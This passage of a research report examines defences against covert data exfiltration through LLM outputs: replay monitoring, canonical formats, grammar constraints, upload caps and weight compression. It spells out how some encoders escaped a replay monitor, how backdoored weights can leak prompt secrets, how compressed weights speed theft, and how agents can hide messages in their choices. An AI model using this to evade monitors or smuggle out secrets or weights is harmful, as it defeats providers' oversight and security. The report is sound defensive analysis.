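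A small calibration sample may also have helped the encoder. The researchers estimated the honest rates from 125 responses per model. Even for an event that never occurred in those responses, their method puts the upper bound on its rate at 5.6%, so an encoder that triggers the event in 5% of responses can do so indefinitely without building up evidence. With 12,500 calibration responses, the bound would be 0.06%. A provider has enough traffic for that, so it could probably catch some of the encoders that escaped detection here. More calibration wouldn't help against an encoder that keeps its mismatches within the honest rate at every margin.

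The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model. However, these runs repeatedly sampled the same 250 responses, so they are weak evidence about other traffic.

### Why the alarm for single tokens failed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried an alarm based on the three classes of Rinberg and colleagues, which went off at the first dangerous token. It went off in 98.4% of honest runs with Llama-3.2-3B and in every honest run with the other models. It never caught the encoder that lacked the seed, because that encoder used only tokens that the model ranked highly, so its mismatches counted as suspicious rather than dangerous. In honest traffic, the random numbers occasionally favour a low-ranked token, and if the two servers then disagree, the mismatch counts as dangerous.

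This failure is compatible with the low false-positive rate in the earlier paper's abstract. A 98.4% alarm rate implies that about 4 of Llama's 250 honest responses contained a dangerous token. The 250 responses had about 52,000 tokens in total, so if each of the 4 contained one dangerous token, the rate was about 0.008% per token. Even that rate makes a false alarm nearly certain over 250 responses.

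The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier scheme. Rinberg and colleagues left open how a provider should combine evidence from many tokens, and the rule tested here ignored suspicious tokens. A rule that counted them might well have detected the encoder without the seed. The e-process is still the better choice for a provider that monitors continuously, because its limit on false alarms doesn't depend on how long the monitoring lasts.

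The encoder that knows the seed may be more realistic, since an attacker who controls the whole server can probably read the seed. Keeping the seed secret requires a separate, protected sampler or a system that reveals the randomness only after the server has committed to its choice. However, both encoders in the experiments needed a receiver who could get the probabilities of the most likely tokens from the provider's API. Anthropic's API, for example, doesn't return them. Withholding these probabilities would stop the decoders in the experiments, but an attacker could design a slower code that needs only the text.

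### A stolen key and a stolen model

The rates that escaped detection are tiny, but their importance depends on the size of the secret. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,500 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 280 tokens per response, so the key would fit in roughly 30 responses. Over 250 responses, the encoder that the monitor never caught on that model could have sent about 2,100 bits, enough for eight such keys.

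At the same rate, smuggling out the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If a provider sends out a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens at four bytes each, a thief who used every response would need nearly three years. Without replay, a thief with a perfect encoder at 1.6 bits per token would need 20 days.

Replay can make stealing a large model very slow, and a limit on uploads can slow it further, but replay can't be relied on to protect passwords and keys or to stop a short signal to an accomplice. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues draw the same distinction. A company can protect small secrets better by keeping them off the inference server, but it can't do this with the weights because the server needs them to run the model.

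### Payloads from the model's own weights

Replay can't expose a payload that comes from the model itself. The seed determines which token is sampled from the logits, but the payload has already influenced those logits. The verification server runs the same weights on the same prompt, so it computes the same logits and produces the same tokens, including the hidden message.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes the same kind of attack as TrojanStego, in which an attacker fine-tunes an open model to leak secrets from its prompts. A company that replayed every response on that model would find only the usual benign mismatches. Replaying the responses on the model as it was before fine-tuning would produce many more mismatches, but the same would happen if the fine-tuning were harmless.

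Replay does help if someone swaps the weights after the company has approved them. The verification server still has the approved version, so replay should detect a changed model, given how quickly it detected a quantized one. It can also reveal an instruction that an attacker on the inference server adds to a prompt, because the logged prompt doesn't contain it. If the instruction is already in the original prompt, for example inside a document that a user uploads, the log includes it and the replay reproduces whatever the model hid in response.

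## Restricting output formats, randomness and volume

A defender can limit the size of a hidden payload without knowing who is encoding it or how. If a format permits N different outputs, a receiver can tell at most N payloads apart, so one output carries at most log₂ N bits. This bound holds without a reference model or a clean copy of the suspected model, so it also covers payloads that come from the model's own weights. Replay misses those payloads because it reproduces them.

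Suppose a model sorts customer complaints and returns each one as a record in JSON, a text format in which named keys hold values. Five of the record's six keys each hold one of four permitted values, such as "low", "medium", "high" and "critical", and the sixth holds a free-text note of 50 tokens. The keys can come in any order, and the space after each colon and comma is optional.

| What the encoder can vary | Alternatives | Bits | What removes it |
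|---|---|---|---|
| A space after each of 6 colons and 5 commas | 2,048 | 11 | Fixed spacing |
| The order of the six keys | 720 | 9.5 | Fixed order |
| Five fields with four permitted values | 1,024 | 10 | Fewer fields or values |
| A note of 50 tokens, at 1 bit per token | About 10¹⁵ | 50 | A shorter note, or none |

Fixing the spacing and the order removes 20.5 of the 80.5 bits, and the user loses nothing. Dropping the note removes another 50. That figure assumes natural-looking text. Arbitrary tokens could carry 17 bits each, or 850 in all, but a perplexity filter would flag them.

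At 80.5 bits per record, an encoder needs four records to send a 256-bit key. At 10 bits per record it needs 26, which is still very few, but sending the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples at that rate would take 800 billion records.

The bound covers only the content of the output. The timing and number of messages can also carry information, so the defender has to limit those separately. A separate machine also has to check or rewrite each record on its way out, because an attacker who controls the inference server can ignore any format rule the server is supposed to apply.

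### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes the sampler's random choices. On an honest server, the prompt then determines the text, except at occasional numerical near-ties. A receiver who already has the prompt and the model therefore learns almost nothing from the answer.

Greedy decoding does not remove information that a model encodes in its most likely token. If a fine-tuned model's top choice depends on a secret in the prompt, greedy decoding outputs that choice every time. This even helps the receiver, because random sampling would sometimes pick a token that stands for the wrong bit.

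A tampered sampler can ignore the setting, but a defender can easily catch it by replay, which needs no seed in this case.

Greedy decoding may barely reduce accuracy on tasks with a single right answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, repeated the main maths experiments at temperatures of 0 and 0.3, and accuracy differed by only 1 to 3 percentage points. However, a temperature of 0.3 is close to greedy. A service that offers users several alternative drafts can't use greedy decoding, because every draft would be the same.

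### Canonical formats and active wardens

A canonical format allows only one way to write each permitted content. To enforce one, a program reads the model's output into a list of values, discards the original text, and writes the values out again by fixed rules. It might put the keys in alphabetical order, leave out optional spaces, and write every number in one notation, so that 0.5, 0.50 and 5e-1 all come out the same. This removes anything an encoder hid in the formatting, even if nobody suspected it was there.

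In prose, the program can delete invisible characters, reduce repeated spaces to one and replace lookalike letters from other alphabets. These details can hold more hidden data than the wording does. A 1,000-character answer has 999 gaps between characters, so one optional invisible mark in each gap would carry 999 bits. The wording of the same answer, at 1 bit per token over roughly 250 tokens, would carry about 250 bits.

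Both kinds of clean-up restrict every encoder whose output passes through the program, including a tampered sampler, as long as the attacker can't also tamper with the program. Neither affects a payload hidden in the values or the words.

Network engineers worked on the same problem two decades earlier. A sender can set some fields in an internet packet freely without affecting delivery, so those fields can carry hidden data. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues built a firewall component that rewrites such fields, described in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (2003). The component is an active warden because it alters messages, as the wartime postal censor did, whereas a passive warden only watches them. Researchers had discussed active wardens for nearly twenty years, but according to Fisk and colleagues, nobody had published a working one for network traffic.

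Minimal Requisite Fidelity is a level of accuracy that is acceptable to the user but destroys the covert message. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a system that routes all traffic through wardens, which preserve the open communication and remove extraneous or ambiguous information. The same idea applies to numbers in a record. If a user needs a temperature to one decimal place and the model reports five, the four extra digits can carry 13 hidden bits, and rounding removes them.

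It is hard to know which invisible characters and spaces users need. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate some letters, and in Python the spaces at the start of a line affect what the program does. A cleaner that removed all of these would damage output that contains no hidden message.

Fisk and colleagues distinguish structured carriers, such as internet protocols, from unstructured ones, such as images. A specification defines what each part of a structured carrier means, so a warden can completely eliminate certain channels with high assurance. For an image, the warden can only add noise up to the point where people would notice. Every part of the complaint record except the note is structured. The note is closer to an image because no specification determines which of two good sentences is right.

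Later research on networks found that fixed rules work poorly against senders who adapt. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels that automatically adjust to get past new filters. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021) describes a warden with fixed rules as ineffective against such senders compared with one that changes its rules. If the rules leave some variants alone, an adaptive encoder can move the payload into them. A fully canonical format leaves no variants in the layout, so the encoder has to hide the payload in the values.

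### Closed lists and grammars

A closed list makes the model choose from fixed options instead of writing freely, so it can't hide a message in its wording. The choice itself can still carry up to log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of options, or 2 bits for a field with four options. This limit holds for any encoding method if a separate program rejects values that aren't on the list.

Grammar-constrained decoding applies such rules while the model is writing. A grammar is a formal set of rules that defines every valid output. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how, after each token, a parser checks the text so far and finds which tokens the grammar allows next. The software sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the allowed tokens to add up to 1 before the sampler chooses one. The method works with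 any way of choosing tokens, including greedy decoding.

The grammar limits a hidden payload only as far as it limits the possible outputs. A general JSON grammar permits any text as a value, so it removes hardly any capacity. A grammar that fixes the keys, their order, the spacing and the four permitted values for each field leaves only the 10 bits in the five fields. This limit applies even to a model that hides content through its own weights, because the software removes invalid tokens after the model has computed its probabilities. A tampered sampler can skip this removal, but a second check outside the server would reject any invalid record.

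Masking tokens one at a time also distorts the probabilities of complete outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. If the model assigns equal probability to all strings, each of the 17 valid ones should have a probability of 1/17. But the first digit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears half the time.

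Honest outputs now follow the masked distribution, so a defender who tests for hidden messages by expecting 00000 once in 17 outputs would flag honest traffic. The masking also reduces how much a perfect encoder can hide. The 17 strings could carry up to log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, but an encoder that matches the masked distribution can carry only that distribution's entropy, 3 bits.

Correcting the distortion exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations at each step, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. Özgü and colleagues estimate the correction instead. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs, record which are valid, and train a small model to predict the probability of a valid ending from the parser's state and the candidate token. On average, this reduced the KL divergence from the undistorted distribution to between a fifth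 and a quarter of its value under masking, and took at most 1.25 times as long. A provider that uses such a correction also has to apply it in any replay, or honestly generated tokens will fail to match.

### The cost to answer quality

Asking a model to write in a strict format can make it reason worse, but researchers disagree about how much. Restrictions applied after the model has finished writing, such as sorting the keys in its output, can't have this effect.

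The debate goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely* (2024), which used simple schemas with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. According to Fan, the paper found that format constraints significantly reduced reasoning ability, and that stricter constraints reduced it more.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of format instructions from that of constrained decoding by testing models with the instructions alone and then with both. They tested six open models on maths, science and logic in four formats. Of 144 comparisons with free-form answers, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. The instructions accounted for an average loss of 3.9 percentage points and constrained decoding for 1.6. Correcting the probabilities that constrained decoding distorts would therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

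Recent commercial models did better. With instructions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano scored slightly higher on average than they did in free form. But GPT-5.4-nano did badly when formats other than JSON were enforced, and its maths accuracy fell by 59 points under an enforced XML grammar. Enforced JSON changed its scores by no more than 5 points on any of the three tests. A provider therefore has to test the exact combination of model, format and enforcement that it plans to use.

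Fan reports a much larger loss for Haiku 4.5, which fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard competition maths when it had to answer in JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, from 89.3% to 88.7%. The difference from Lee and colleagues' result for Haiku probably comes from the set-up. Fan used only the hardest problems and a long schema that required known values, a plan and verified steps, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers that reached the token limit.

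Fan attributes the loss of accuracy to formatting competing with reasoning when a model has little spare capacity. The token limit can't fully explain the loss, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit high enough that no answer was cut off. But Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate without JSON, so spare capacity is hard to measure except by the loss it is meant to explain. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy also fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

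Other evidence suggests that formats often do no harm. Fan cites work by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints can improve generated code when they fit the target language, and that a model with 2 billion parameters benefited more than one with 32 billion.

The most worrying result for a defender concerns formats that leave a model no room to reason. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer only through a function call, in which a model fills in the inputs of a program, its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free form. A record whose fields accept only values from fixed lists could also reduce accuracy.

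The remedy is to let the model reason freely before it fills in the record. This raised Haiku's accuracy in Fan's experiment from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% in free form, and Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss by separating the two steps. The free-form reasoning can hold a large payload, but the provider can protect against an outside receiver by keeping the reasoning on its own machines and sending out only the record. If the model hides reasoning for its own later use, a strict format for the final answer doesn't help, because the channel is the reasoning itself.

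### Length limits and caps on uploads

A length limit cuts off any hidden data past the limit but doesn't change how much each token can carry. No encoder can exceed the limit if a separate machine enforces it, but an encoder can split its message across several answers. The length of an answer can also carry a message. If an answer can have any length from 1 to 500 tokens, the choice of length carries up to 9 bits. The provider can remove these bits by padding answers to a fixed size.

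A cap on total uploads also limits payloads split across answers. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one to protect model weights in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Most secrets are small compared with the traffic that leaves a company, but weights are very large. If everything a model writes over its lifetime took up less space than its weights, a provider could cap uploads at the size of that output and still serve its users. A thief who had taken over every inference server would then be unable to send out a complete copy of the weights.

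Greenblatt expects a company's best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, because heavier use would justify spending more on training a better model. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, so a one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters would train on 20 trillion tokens. If it generated that many for users, the plain text would take up about 80 terabytes, far more than the weights.

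His answer is to compress the text with a weaker model that the company wouldn't mind losing:

1. An outer data centre receives the user's question and passes it to an inner one, along with a sampling seed.
2. The strong model, which exists only in the inner centre, writes the answer.
3. The inner centre compresses the answer with the weaker model, so that tokens the weaker model finds predictable take up almost no space.
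4. The outer centre has the same weaker model, restores the text and sends it to the user.

Greenblatt considers it plausible that this would reduce the text to 0.1 bits per token. The 20 trillion tokens would then take up a quarter of a terabyte, well below the size of the weights. Ten times as many tokens would take up 2.5 terabytes, and a hundred times as many would take up 25. The argument therefore depends on how much people use the model, which is Greenblatt's main uncertainty. It is weaker for small, cheap models, which write far more text relative to their size.

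The provider can reduce uploads further by keeping prompts, rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning inside. Compression also makes hidden messages easier to notice, because a receiver can't extract more bits from the text than were uploaded. Hiding 1 bit per token would therefore raise uploads from 0.1 bits per token to at least 1.

A cap on output volume limits how much data a tampered sampler or a leaking model can send out, provided that separate hardware counts the data and the provider closes other routes. It does little to stop small secrets from leaking. An attacker could also use the model inside the data centre without stealing it.

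Greenblatt argues that an output cap somewhat above the size of the weights would still help, because a thief could use only a fraction of the traffic without making answers noticeably worse. Distribution-preserving encoders weaken that argument, since they use nearly all of a text's entropy without changing its quality. A better reason such a cap would help is that the thief has to receive the text, and most of it goes to other people.

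He gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break in physically, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. He noted that he wasn't a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

Anthropic adopted a version of the idea when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold the weights. If unusual traffic suggests that someone is stealing the weights, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. In a longer report on the same protections, Anthropic called this control more experimental than the others, most of which followed established practice.

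Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still listed the controls first among its protections for model weights, but made the more modest claim that they make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. The report excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as governments that target the company with new methods of attack. These are some of the attackers most capable of tampering with an inference server.

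A stricter step is to cut the servers off from outside networks. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* expressed doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By the roadmap's October update, Anthropic planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon, and had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights.

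### Making the weights smaller

A thief can respond to an upload cap by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the number of days a theft takes as

T = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the number of bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a probability p of noticing each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

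Compression that halves c halves the time the theft takes and can greatly improve the thief's chances. In the earlier example, a thief who hid 0.03 bits per token in a terabyte of text a day needed about 1,070 days to steal a one-terabyte model. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size cuts this to 67 days. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of success rises from about 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 2.

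A thief can compress a model this far because they can accept a damaged copy and repair it later, whereas a provider has to keep its own model fast and accurate. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, and repeated this for the remaining errors. After restoring the weights, they trained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data.

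This reduced storage for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 1.6%. Random weights that received the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed weights must have preserved the knowledge. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to a 14-fold reduction. The gain is smaller if the provider already stores the model at 4 or 8 bits.

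They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they based that estimate only on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked. Their experiments on working models stopped at 7 billion parameters, so the figure for the largest commercial models could be quite different.

A defender who relied on a cap for a fixed margin of safety would have to lower the cap in proportion. As another response, Greenblatt suggests regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons. This doesn't change what the model computes, but an attacker would have to do extra work to fit together pieces stolen on different days. Brown and colleagues tested a defence of this kind and one that makes weights harder to compress, but they prefer marking the weights so that investigators can trace a stolen copy. Marking takes few resources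 and is fairly robust, but it only helps after the theft.

### Payloads in the choice of answer

Even a canonical record with no note lets the model choose the values of its five fields. These can carry the full 10 bits only if all 1,024 combinations would look acceptable. If someone can check the correct values, the encoder has to enter wrong ones to send a message. Each field has three wrong values, so allowing at most one wrong field gives 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 versions of the record, or 4 bits. But 15 out of 16 random payloads would then put an error in the record, and that error rate would look suspicious in a small audit.

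Many questions have more than one correct answer, and a model can hide a message in which one it chooses. An agent that books travel may find eight equally good flights, and its choice can convey 3 bits to anyone who sees the booking. *Hand and Brain*, by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, uses the term agentic steganography for messages hidden in what a model chooses to do, such as which algorithm to implement, rather than in how it writes. No restriction on layout removes such a message, and greedy decoding doesn't remove it either if it comes from the model's own weights.

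The defender can also make some of these choices canonical. A rule that always picks the cheapest flight, and breaks ties by taking the earliest and then the first in alphabetical order, removes the 3 bits, as long as a trusted program can compare the options. No such rule exists for the design of a program or the argument of an essay, because nobody can list the acceptable versions in advance. To remove the capacity for hidden messages in those choices, the defender would have to take away decisions that the user wanted the model to make.
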